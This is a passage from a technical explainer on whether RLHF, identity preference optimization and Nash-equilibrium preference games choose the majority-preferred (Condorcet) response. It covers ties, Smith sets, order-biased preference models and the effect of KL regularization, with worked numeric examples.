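The theorem therefore describes a reward model that memorizes the labels for each prompt. Such a model reproduces individual choices but has no basis for scoring responses to new prompts. Developers train reward models to score responses that nobody has labeled, so the averaging case is probably closer to practice. That makes single labels a weaker explanation for RLHF's success. The theorem doesn't determine how much a particular reward model averages over similar prompts, so this has to be measured.

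### How many labelers a majority vote needs

If every label records the population's majority choice, pooling similar prompts does no harm, because all the labels on corresponding pairs agree. But a developer observes only the majority in a sample. Suppose the developer draws three labelers independently for each pair, from a large population with the same shares as the running example. A 60 percent majority then wins the vote 64.8 percent of the time. On a single prompt, y3 is the Condorcet winner in the sampled votes with probability 0.42, and y1 is with probability 0.35. With five labelers per pair, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.32. Identifying the majority on one 60–40 pair with 95 percent reliability takes about 65 labelers.

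Pooling can then help or hurt. If y3 wins a share q of the votes against each rival, its average win rate exceeds y1's when 2q > 1 + (1 − q), or q > 2/3. With three labelers, q = 0.648, so with enough similar prompts the reward model still ranks y1 first. With five, q = 0.683 and the model ranks y3 first.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their modified objective needs many more labelers and much more data. They treat one label per comparison as the usual practice, since a second would roughly double the annotation cost. They consider RLHF's consistency under that practice largely incidental. Halpern and colleagues, by contrast, say that many prominent deployments take a majority vote before fitting the reward and discard the size of the majority as noise.

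Majority votes can also help when the reward model can't score each response separately. Xiao and colleagues credit Ge and colleagues with showing that the majority-vote loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. In the earlier example with six responses, the Condorcet winner a' lost first place to its near-copy a. A linear reward can express the majority ranking in that example, so fitting majority labels recovers the ranking and puts a' first. The guarantee does not apply if the features cannot express the majority ranking.

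### Unbounded rewards and the KL penalty

The unlimited lead that puts the Condorcet winner first also disables the KL penalty. For finite rewards, the RLHF policy at strength τ is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), so for any rival y of the winner y*,

π_τ(y) / π_τ(y*) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y*)] · exp(−[r(y*) − r(y)] / τ).

If the reward gap grows without limit, this ratio goes to zero at every finite τ. The limiting policy then puts all its probability on y*, as long as the reference model gives y* some probability. RLHF with exact majority labels therefore meets even the strictest standard of Condorcet consistency, but raising τ to keep the model close to π_ref has no effect.

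Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem for two responses in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy never produces the other, whatever the value of τ. They add that the problem is more common when there are only a few labels, because a true preference of 80 percent can easily look like 100 percent. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

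The theorems of Xiao and colleagues thus rely on the same kind of data that Azar and colleagues warn about. After a majority vote, 50.1 percent support leads to the same unlimited reward gap as unanimity. Ties don't avoid the problem, because the Copeland result assumes an odd number of labelers or an arbitrary tie-break. If labelers are indifferent between two paraphrases of the best answer, the tie-break gives one of them all the probability. With single labels in the running example, there is a 0.36 probability that the limiting policy always produces y3 and a 0.40 probability that it always produces y1. In the remaining cases, the rewards tie and the policy stays at π_ref.

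Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how RLHF converts preferences into rewards. They study a general objective,

maximize over π: E_{y∼π, y'∼μ}[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ is the distribution that supplies the comparison responses and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit. Raising a response's support from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to its value, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.31.

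In practice, training stops before the rewards become infinite. Consider two responses with free rewards that start out equal, where the labels always favor the same one. Under continuous gradient ascent on log σ(g), the reward gap g after training time t satisfies

g + e^g = 1 + 2t.

The gap grows roughly as the logarithm of t, so reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. The KL penalty still has some effect, but the gap now depends on how long training ran and doesn't reflect the size of the majority.

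Penalizing large rewards has a similar effect. With majority labels in the running example and one loss term per pair, the squared penalty from earlier gives y3 a lead of 1.76 over y1 at λ = 0.1, and 3.39 at λ = 0.01. With a uniform reference model and τ = 1, the resulting policies give y3 about 83 and 97 percent. The labels and the KL strength are the same in both cases, so λ also affects how far the policy moves from the reference model, which developers expect τ to control. The penalty can also keep the Condorcet winner from ranking first if that response rarely appears in the data, because few comparisons then move its reward away from zero.

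Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting explains why standard RLHF may be more robust than DPO. The rewards that best fit 0-or-1 labels are infinite, but in practice reward models learn finite ones, which keeps the policy closer to π_ref. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although early stopping can provide some of it. Finite rewards are also why Xiao and colleagues need τ to be small enough for policy training to preserve the winner.

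As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then its average win rate against μ. Because this rate lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty stays effective even when preferences are unanimous. But the average win rate is the Borda score, so with the original shares and uniform μ, IPO still ranks y1 above y3.

Replacing the shares with majority labels gives scores of 0.833 for y3, 0.500 for y1 and 0.167 for y2. This puts the Condorcet winner first, and the penalty still works. However, the winner's lead can be as small as 1/n under uniform sampling, because the runner-up may lose just one contest. With a thousand responses and τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.001 raises the winner's odds against the runner-up by only about 1 percent over the reference model.

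## Why does the unregularized preference game choose the Condorcet winner?

Reward fitting and IPO both rank a response by its average win rate against a fixed distribution of comparison responses. In the preference game, the comparison responses come from an opponent whose policy can change. Suppose the opponent in the running example starts by choosing uniformly from the three responses. The best reply is y1, which wins 63.3 percent of the time. But the best reply to y1 is y3, which beats it 60 percent of the time, and the best reply to y3 is y3 itself. Always beating y2 does not help y1 against an opponent that never produces y2.

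### The proof

Liu and colleagues prove that when a Condorcet winner y* exists, the game without KL terms has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players always produce y*. The argument below reaches the same conclusion from two facts: y* beats every other response, and any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself because P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1 for any two policies.

Suppose both players always produce y*, so that each wins half the time. If one of them switches to a policy π, its win rate becomes

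P(π ≻ y*) = π(y*)·(1/2) + Σ_{y≠y*} π(y) P(y ≻ y*).

Every P(y ≻ y*) in the sum is at most 1/2 − δ, so

P(π ≻ y*) ≤ 1/2 − δ(1 − π(y*)).

This is below 1/2 for any policy that gives some probability to another response. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

No other equilibrium exists. In any equilibrium with policies π and π', either player could copy the other and win half the time, so each must already win at least half the time. Their win rates sum to 1, so each wins exactly half. If π gave any probability to a response other than y*, the opponent could do better by switching to y*, so the policies would not be in equilibrium. Therefore π puts all its probability on y*, and by the same argument so does π'.

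Conversely, Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, an equilibrium in which the players don't randomize exists only when there is a Condorcet winner. They credit Duersch and coauthors with a similar 2012 result for symmetric zero-sum games in general, and add that the equilibrium is unique.

The proof uses only the comparisons that involve y*, so comparisons among the losing responses don't matter. The distribution from which a developer samples pairs for labeling doesn't matter either, as long as the shares are accurate. In the running example, y1 and y2 both lose to y3 by 40 to 60, so a policy's win rate against y3 is 0.5 − 0.1(1 − π(y3)). This reaches one half only when the policy always chooses y3. The share of y2 in the comparison data does not affect this win rate, although it decided the reward ranking when it passed 20 percent.

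The inequality also shows how precisely the game has to be solved. If a policy wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against every opponent, it must give y* a probability of at least 1 − ε/δ. With a margin of δ = 0.1, a policy that never wins less than 49 percent of the time must produce y* at least 90 percent of the time. With δ = 0.01, a policy that meets the same standard might never produce y*, even though the exact solution always produces y* for any positive margin.

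### A cycle among the losing responses

Comparisons among the losing responses don't affect the result, so the game chooses the Condorcet winner even if those responses form a cycle. The table gives all the shares for the four-response example from Liu and colleagues, in which y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle and y4 beats all three.

| P(y ≻ y') | y' = y1 | y' = y2 | y' = y3 | y' = y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
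| y = y1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y = y2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y = y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y = y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Without y4, the players would, at equilibrium, produce y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, a mixture that wins exactly half the time against each of them. Against y4, this mixture wins only 48 percent of the time, and no mixture of the three wins more than 49 percent. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to produce y4.

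Because of the cycle, no reward can reproduce every majority in this table, but a cycle alone doesn't prevent reward fitting from ranking the Condorcet winner first. With uniform sampling, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks y4 first because y4 also has the highest average win rate. The fit ranks y3 above y4 only if y1's share of the sampled responses exceeds y2's by more than 50 percentage points.

### Ties

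A response that ties with a rival at exactly 1/2 is not a Condorcet winner, even if it beats every other response. Always producing it is still an equilibrium, because no response beats it, but it is never the only equilibrium.

To show this, let y* be the unbeaten response and T the set of responses that tie with it. The game restricted to T has a solution, a mixture that wins at least half the time against each member of T. Suppose we move a small amount of probability from y* to that mixture. The new policy still ties with y* and wins at least half the time against each member of T. If the amount is small enough, it also beats every other response, because y* beats them by a fixed margin. So the new policy is also a solution.

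Suppose that one of the three labelers who rank y3 first in the running example drops out. Two labelers now rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 and two rank y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. Then y3 ties with both other responses, and y1 beats y2 unanimously. Any policy that never produces y2 is a solution, whether it always produces y1, always produces y3 or mixes the two. The training algorithm and starting point determine which solution a run reaches. A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique again, but no response then gets all the probability.

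Liu and colleagues assume that there are no ties. They argue that an odd number of labelers rules out ties, and that a more precise comparison can break any that remain. The first argument only works if each labeler has a strict preference. If everyone is indifferent between two paraphrases of the best answer, the two tie however many labelers there are. The game's solution then puts all its probability on the two paraphrases but doesn't determine the split between them, which is harmless if the texts are equivalent.

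A slight preference between two responses affects the result more than indifference does. If 51 percent of labelers prefer one wording of the best answer, that wording is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### When no response beats all the others

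Without a Condorcet winner or ties, the solution is always a mixture of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that every equilibrium policy produces only responses from the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. When there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. Otherwise, if there are no ties, it contains at least three responses, and Liu and colleagues show that these form a single cycle.

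The argument is similar to the one for uniqueness. Suppose a policy π sometimes produces responses from outside the Smith set. The opponent can use π restricted to the set, with its probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. (If π never produces responses from the set, the opponent can produce any member of it.) The two players are evenly matched on average when π produces a response from inside the set, but the opponent wins more than half the time when π produces one from outside. So π wins less than half the time overall and can't be a solution.

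In the earlier three-way cycle, where each majority is two thirds, the solution gives each response a probability of 1/3. This policy wins half the time against any opponent, while a policy that always produces y1 loses to y3 two times out of three. If the majorities in a three-response cycle differ in size, each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the four-response example without y4, the widest margin was y3's win over y1, so y2, which beats y3, had the highest probability, 2/3.

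The solution need not include every response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, where each majority is two thirds. The only solution mixes y1, y2 and y3 equally. It never produces y4, which beats y1 but loses to y2 and y3, and so wins only four ninths of the time against the mixture.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set to defend majority comparison for long texts, where a single winner may not exist. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, they imagine a set of good summaries, each of which a majority prefers to any summary outside the set. They consider any summary from this set adequate, even if people disagree about which is best.

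### How much the payoff can change

Shi and colleagues ask whether the game must use the share P(y ≻ y') itself as its payoff. They study

max over π, min over π' of Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') Ψ(P(y ≻ y')),

where Ψ is any function that turns a share into a payoff. The transformed game may treat the two players differently, so they define the solution as the policy of the player choosing π. They assume that distinct responses never tie.

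The game is Condorcet-consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The condition says that losing must give a strictly lower payoff than a tie, and winning must give at least the payoff of a tie. It is sufficient for the same reason as before. A player who always produces y* gets at least Ψ(1/2), whatever the opponent does. Any other policy gets less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always produces y*.

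A game with two responses shows that the condition is also necessary. If the payoff for losing were at least as high as the payoff for a tie, the player could guarantee Ψ(1/2) by choosing the losing response, and could guarantee no more by choosing the winner. If the payoffs for losing and winning were both lower than the payoff for a tie, the player would do better by randomizing between the two responses.

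Smith consistency is a stronger property. It requires every solution to stay inside the Smith set, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. For functions that are continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues show that it holds if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

A win must also raise the payoff above its value at a tie by exactly as much as the corresponding loss lowers it. The table shows how both conditions apply to four payoffs.

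| Payoff Ψ(t) | Condorcet-consistent | Smith-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| t | yes | yes |
| log[t/(1 − t)] | yes | yes |
| min(t, 1/2) | yes | no |
| 1 if t > 2/3, 0 if t < 1/3, otherwise 1/2 | no | no |

The log-odds payoff in the second row makes the general objective of Azar and colleagues equivalent to RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model. In the game, the payoff under that model is r(y) − r(y'). The player cannot affect r(y'), so it maximizes r(y). When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the log-odds game still finds the Condorcet winner, but RLHF may not. (A unanimous preference, such as y1 over y2 in the running example, has infinite log-odds and needs a finite cap. The solution is y3 for any cap that leaves the 60–40 payoffs unchanged.) So when RLHF misses the winner, the cause is the averaging in the reward fit, not the log-odds scale.

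The payoff min(t, 1/2) treats every win as a tie but still counts losses in full. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with majorities of two thirds, and each of them beats a fourth response d by 55 to 45. A player who always produces d gets at least 0.45. Against an opponent who mixes a, b and c equally, each of those three averages only (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.444. The solution is therefore to always produce d, the one response that loses to all the others. Because the payoff satisfies the condition for Condorcet consistency, such a response can be the solution only when there is no Condorcet winner.

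The last payoff in the table counts every split between one third and two thirds as even. In the running example, it turns y3's two 60–40 wins into ties but keeps y1's unanimous win over y2. The resulting payoffs are the same as in the example with four labelers, so any mixture of y1 and y3 is again a solution.

### Preference models that depend on the order of the responses

Shi and colleagues treat a trained preference model's estimates as another transformation of P, and conclude that errors in the size of a majority don't break Condorcet consistency. If the model predicts 51 or 90 percent for y3 over y1 instead of 60, the solution is still y3. But if the model gets the direction of the majority wrong, predicting 49 percent for y3 over y1 and 51 percent for y1 over y3, then y1 becomes the Condorcet winner of the estimated preferences and gets all the probability mass.

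The model must get the direction right in both orders. True shares satisfy P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 by definition, but a network that reads two responses in sequence can give estimates that don't sum to 1 when the responses are swapped. Shi and colleagues say that several preference models used in practice, including the one Munos and colleagues describe, do not guarantee this identity, and they warn that the resulting policy may not be Smith-consistent. The payoff min(t, 1/2) illustrates the danger, since a model would produce it by estimating every loss correctly but predicting an even split for every win.

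The Condorcet winner can also receive less than full probability. Suppose a preference model in the running example adds 0.15 to the share of whichever response comes first, up to a maximum of 1, and the developer fixes the comparison of any response with itself at 1/2. The model then predicts 0.75 for y3 over y1 when y3 comes first, and 0.55 for y1 over y3 when y1 comes first. For the player whose response comes first, the solution is to produce y1 with probability 5/6 and y3 with probability 1/6. By the model's estimates, this policy wins at least 54.2 percent of the time, while y3 alone guarantees only 50 percent.

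The solution changes abruptly as the bonus grows. It stays at y3 for any bonus below the winner's margin of 0.1, but a bonus of 0.11 gives y1 about 95 percent of the probability. This happens because the correction applies only to the self-comparisons. If they received the same 0.15 bonus as the other comparisons, the order effect would favor every response equally, and y3 would keep all the probability.

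A simple repair is to query the model in both orders and use

[P_θ(y ≻ y') + 1 − P_θ(y' ≻ y)] / 2,

where P_θ is the model's estimate with the first-named response in first position. These averages satisfy the identity automatically and equal 1/2 when the two responses are the same. In the example, they give 0.6 for y3 over y1, the true share. The repair doubles the number of queries, and it cannot correct a model that gets the direction wrong on average.

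### A simulation with three colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The prompt asked for a favorite color among red, blue and green. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colors uniformly and recorded which one a random member of a simulated population chose. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF, using a second copy as the reward model, and trained a third with self-play preference optimization (SPO), an algorithm that Swamy and coauthors published in 2024.

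In each round of SPO, the model samples several answers to the prompt. Each answer's reward is the average share of voters who prefer it to the other sampled answers. This is a Borda score, but it compares answers against the current policy, which changes during training. So even if training first favors y1 in the running example, it switches to y3 once y2 falls below the 20 percent threshold.

| Simulated population | RLHF | SPO |
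|---|---|---|
| The five labelers, three colors | red, near 1 | blue, near 1 |
| The five labelers, red and blue only | blue, near 1 | blue, near 1 |
| Three-way cycle | green, 1 | about 1/3 each |

If red is y1, green is y2 and blue is y3, the first row matches the theory for both methods. In the second row, RLHF reverses its choice between red and blue when green is available, although no voter's preference between them has changed. In the cycle, all three colors have the same Borda score, and RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute that choice to the randomness of training.

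Sampling error probably doesn't explain the results in the first row. Each pair of colors came up about 683 times, so an observed share has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and a 60 percent majority is more than five standard errors from an even split.

But the conditions were close to those of the theorems. SPO looked up the voters' shares in a table, so the experiment didn't test the errors that a trained preference model would introduce. The answers were single words, and 10 percent of each SPO batch was sampled uniformly from the three colors, so all three kept appearing in training. The two training runs also differed in length, batch size and learning rate. Both runs set the KL penalty to zero.

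## What does KL regularization do to the winner's share?

The results on the preference game so far hold at τ = 0, and the three-color simulation also set the penalty to zero. But essentially all practical RLHF algorithms regularize toward a reference policy, according to the abstract of *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). With a penalty, the trained policy is a compromise between what labelers prefer and what the reference model already tended to produce.

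### The two optimal policies

Start with RLHF and suppose the fitted rewards are finite. Define the policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the RLHF objective gives

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ log Z − τ·KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_r and negative otherwise. So the optimal RLHF policy is π_r, or

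π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

In the preference game, if the opponent's policy π' is fixed, the opponent's penalty is constant, and the other player maximizes the average of P(y ≻ π') minus τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the RLHF problem with the win rate against π' in place of the reward, so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ).

At equilibrium, both players use the same policy. The two roles are symmetric, so swapping the players' equilibrium policies would give another equilibrium, and there is only one. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, also prove that the two policies coincide. The solution therefore satisfies

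π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

π appears on both sides of this formula, so it states a condition the policy must meet but doesn't directly compute the policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* writes the same condition using logits (log-probabilities up to a constant), with the equilibrium logits equal to the reference logits plus the win rates divided by τ. Game theorists call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

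The only difference between the two formulas is that RLHF fixes r(y) before policy training begins, while P(y ≻ π) changes with the policy.

### Why no response gets full mass

The exponential factor in both formulas is positive and finite, so it can shrink a response's probability but can't make it zero. Every response that π_ref can produce keeps some probability at every τ above 0, and the Condorcet winner gets probability 1 only if π_ref already gave it probability 1. Both methods therefore fail the strictest reading of Condorcet consistency as soon as there is any KL penalty.

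If π_ref never produces y*, the trained policy never produces it either, however small the KL penalty. Any winner must then come from the responses that π_ref can produce. A language model normally gives every text some probability, though often a tiny one.

The argument does not apply to RLHF when the rewards are infinite, as they are with exact majority labels. It always applies to the game, because the game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under π_ref, and everyone prefers the first. The first response's win rate is then 0.5 higher than the second's, whatever the policy. At τ = 0.1, the game gives the first response a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or 99.3 percent. RLHF with the same data would give it all the probability at any τ.

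Ye and colleagues consider the remaining randomness an advantage. They say a stochastic policy is closer to how generative language models behave, and the weight on the KL penalty reflects how much the developer trusts the preference model. Like Munos and colleagues, they worry about the preference model's accuracy far from its training data, and they add that labelers may be unrepresentative or make mistakes.

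Neither concern depends much on how the labelers' preferences are split. In the two-response example, no labeler prefers the second response, but it keeps 0.7 percent of the probability because the reference model produces it half the time.

### The five labelers with a penalty

The table applies both formulas to the running example, with a reference model that gives each response a probability of 1/3. The game's shares come from solving the equilibrium condition numerically, and the RLHF shares use the rewards fitted under uniform sampling.

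| τ | Game: y1 | Game: y2 | Game: y3 (winner) | RLHF: y1 | RLHF: y3 (winner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.270 | 0.359 | 0.513 | 0.378 |
| 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.657 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.643 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.146 | 0.026 | 0.828 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.987 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.9999 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

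At τ = 0.01, the model trained on the game would produce a response other than the Condorcet winner about once in 11,000 samples. At τ = 0.1, it would do so more than a third of the time. At τ = 1, the game barely changes the policy, and y1 is slightly more likely than y3.

RLHF moves the policy much further at the same τ because its fitted rewards differ by up to 1.546, while the three responses' win rates against a uniform opponent differ by at most 0.333. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can turn small errors in the reward into large shifts in probability. At τ = 0.1, y1's fitted lead of only 0.305 over y3 makes it about 21 times as likely.

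At τ = 1 (first row), RLHF gives the Condorcet winner slightly more probability than the game does. Both y1 and y3 have above-average rewards under the uniform reference model, so when the penalty is strong, both gain probability and y2 loses it. As τ falls, y2 has little probability left, and y1 gains mostly from y3. Below τ ≈ 0.46, RLHF makes the Condorcet winner less likely than it was before training.

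### Why strong regularization favors y1

The game switches its favorite at a value of τ that can be found exactly. Dividing the equilibrium condition for y3 by the condition for y1, with a uniform reference model, gives

log[π(y3)/π(y1)] = [P(y3 ≻ π) − P(y1 ≻ π)]/τ = [0.1 − 0.5 π(y2)]/τ.

So y3 and y1 are equally likely exactly when the policy produces y2 20 percent of the time, which leaves 40 percent for each of them. The same division for y1 and y2 gives

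log[π(y1)/π(y2)] = 0.5 [1 − π(y3)]/τ.

With shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, this becomes log 2 = 0.3/τ, or τ = 0.3/log 2 ≈ 0.433. Above this value, y1 is more probable than y3, so the game doesn't find the Condorcet winner even in the weakest sense of making it the most probable response.

The 20 percent threshold that decided the reward ranking also applies here, but to the trained policy rather than the distribution from which the developer draws responses for labeling. Training always lowers y2's share because y2 has the lowest win rate against any policy that mixes all three responses. If the penalty is weak enough, that share falls below 20 percent.

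How weak the penalty must be depends on how often the reference model produces y2. Suppose it produces y2 with probability q and splits the rest evenly between y1 and y3. The same steps put the crossover at

τ = 0.3 / log[4q/(1 − q)].

If q is 50 percent, y3 is ahead of y1 only when τ is below about 0.216. If q is 20 percent or less, y3 is ahead at every τ.

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to π_ref, so each response's win rate against the policy is nearly its win rate against π_ref. That win rate is a Borda score with π_ref as the comparison distribution. Writing it as B(y), and keeping only the largest terms when τ is large, the equilibrium condition becomes

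π(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · [1 + (B(y) − 1/2)/τ].

At τ = 1, this approximation gives shares of 0.378, 0.267 and 0.356 for y1, y2 and y3, close to the exact values in the table.

A strongly regularized game thus behaves like RLHF trained on comparisons between the reference model's own responses. In both methods, the responses whose probabilities grow by the largest factor are those with the highest Borda scores against π_ref. Halpern and colleagues show that RLHF keeps this order at every penalty strength, because the rewards don't change. The game doesn't keep it as the policy moves, because beating a response counts for less once the policy has stopped producing it.

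### The game never lowers the winner's share

The game can leave the Condorcet winner behind another response, but it can't make the winner less likely than it was under π_ref. To see why, take the logarithm of the equilibrium condition:

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = P(y ≻ π)/τ − log Z, for every response y.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π_ref). On the right, the average of P(y ≻ π) is P(π ≻ π), the win rate of a policy against itself, which is 1/2. This gives log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref), and putting it back in for y* gives

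log[π(y*)/π_ref(y*)] = [P(y* ≻ π) − 1/2]/τ + KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Condorcet winner wins at least half the time against any policy, so the first term is never negative. KL divergence is never negative either, so the winner's share is at least as large as it was under π_ref. It is strictly larger unless the share under π_ref was 0 or 1.

In the running example at τ = 0.1, y3 wins 53.6 percent of the time against the equilibrium policy, so the first term is 0.357. The KL divergence is 0.300. Together they raise y3's log-probability by 0.657, which multiplies its share by 1.93, from 0.333 to 0.643.

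The formula holds for every response, including those that lose. A response that ties with the policy still gains by the KL term, because losing responses shrink in probability and the total must stay at 1. A response loses share only if its win rate falls below 1/2 by more than τ times the KL divergence. At τ = 0.1, this threshold is a win rate of 47 percent. y1 wins 46.1 percent of the time, so its share drops from 0.333 to 0.306.

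Rearranging the formula shows that P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response y. Munos and colleagues use this expression, computed on sampled pairs of responses, as the training signal in their gradient algorithm. At the equilibrium, every response has the same average signal, so the expected gradient is zero.

For RLHF, the same steps give

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = [r(y) − E_{z∼π} r(z)]/τ + KL(π ‖ π_ref).

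The game and RLHF differ in the first term. In the game, the Condorcet winner always does at least as well as the policy's average response, but in RLHF its fitted reward can be below the policy's average reward. For y3 at τ = 0.1, the first term is −2.91 and the KL term is 0.91. Their sum, about −2.00, cuts y3's share from 0.333 to 0.045.

### How fast the share rises as the penalty shrinks

A stronger bound comes from comparing the winner with the rest of the policy. Let ρ be the policy π with y* removed and the other probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and let ρ_ref be the same for π_ref. For any rival y, the equilibrium condition gives

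log[π(y*)/π(y)] = log[π_ref(y*)/π_ref(y)] + [P(y* ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π)]/τ.

Averaging over rivals drawn from ρ turns the difference of win rates into P(y* ≻ π) − P(ρ ≻ π). Since π is a mixture of y* and ρ, this difference simplifies to P(y* ≻ ρ) − 1/2, whatever the winner's share. Collecting the other terms gives

log[π(y*)/(1 − π(y*))] = log[π_ref(y*)/(1 − π_ref(y*))] + [P(y* ≻ ρ) − 1/2]/τ + KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref).

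The left side is the logarithm of the winner's odds. The second term on the right is at least δ/τ because the winner beats every rival by at least the margin δ. The regularized game therefore multiplies the winner's odds by at least exp(δ/τ).

In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 2 and δ is 0.1. At τ = 0.02, the bound multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, which guarantees a share of 98.67 percent. The exact share is 98.69 percent. At τ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 57.6 percent and the exact share is 64.3 percent. The guaranteed share is lower because the bound omits the last term, which measures how much training has changed the balance between y1 and y2.

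As τ approaches 0, exp(δ/τ) grows without limit, so the winner's share approaches 1 if π_ref gives the winner nonzero probability. This is the weaker kind of Condorcet consistency, and the game has it regardless of how labelers compare the losing responses. But the penalty must be weaker when the winner's margin is smaller. If the margin were 0.01 instead of 0.1, τ would have to be ten times smaller for the same guarantee.

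RLHF has a limit too, but a different one. As τ approaches 0, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward, which in the running example is y1. Weakening the penalty brings the game closer to the Condorcet winner and takes RLHF further away from it. When the fit does rank the winner first, both methods converge to it, but which one gets there at a larger τ depends on the fitted rewards. With two responses, a 60–40 majority and an even reference model, the winner's share at τ = 0.1 is 98.3 percent under RLHF and 73.1 percent in the game. The order reverses in the running example if y2 makes up just under 20 percent of the responses that labelers compare. The fitted reward of y3 is then barely above that of y1, and RLHF needs a much smaller τ than the game to give y3 most of the probability. (Equal values of τ do not put the two policies equally far from the reference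 model, so this is no measure of which method is more efficient.)

The limit also settles a question that the unregularized game leaves open. When responses tie, that game can have many solutions. Let π_0 be any of them and π_τ the solution at strength τ. Switching from π_τ to π_0 can't pay in the regularized game, so

P(π_0 ≻ π_τ) − τ·KL(π_0 ‖ π_ref) ≤ 1/2 − τ·KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref).

Since π_0 wins at least half the time against any policy, π_τ can't have a larger KL divergence from π_ref than π_0 does. As the penalty vanishes, π_τ therefore approaches the solution closest to the reference model. With four labelers, where any mixture of y1 and y3 is a solution, a uniform reference model leads to an even split. If the reference model produced y1 three times as often as y3, the limiting policy would keep that ratio.

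A small KL penalty acts as a tie-break if training finds the regularized equilibrium. When labelers have no preference between two wordings, the reference model determines how often each appears.

### Reaching the equilibrium

Because the policy appears on both sides of the equilibrium condition, an algorithm has to approach it in steps. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimization method. Each step first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference model:

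π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then raises the probability of responses that beat this mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so the final policy itself converges. Many older algorithms guarantee this only for the average of all the policies from training, and storing those policies takes a lot of memory when each one is a large language model.

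The bound gets worse quickly as the penalty shrinks. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 800 steps at τ = 1, 80,000 at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. Real runs may converge much faster, but the guarantee is weakest at the small values of τ where the equilibrium gives the winner nearly all the probability. The guarantee also assumes an idealized setting in which the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately.

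For language models, Munos and colleagues use a gradient version and vary the opponent from the model itself to the reference model. When the opponent is always the reference model, the objective becomes the average win rate against π_ref minus the penalty. This is a regularized Borda rule, which is not equivalent to the game for any value of τ.

PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the trained models on a text-summarization task. It preferred the self-play model to the fixed-opponent model 78.9 percent of the time. A model trained against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, weighted toward the current policy, did better, at 83.7 percent.

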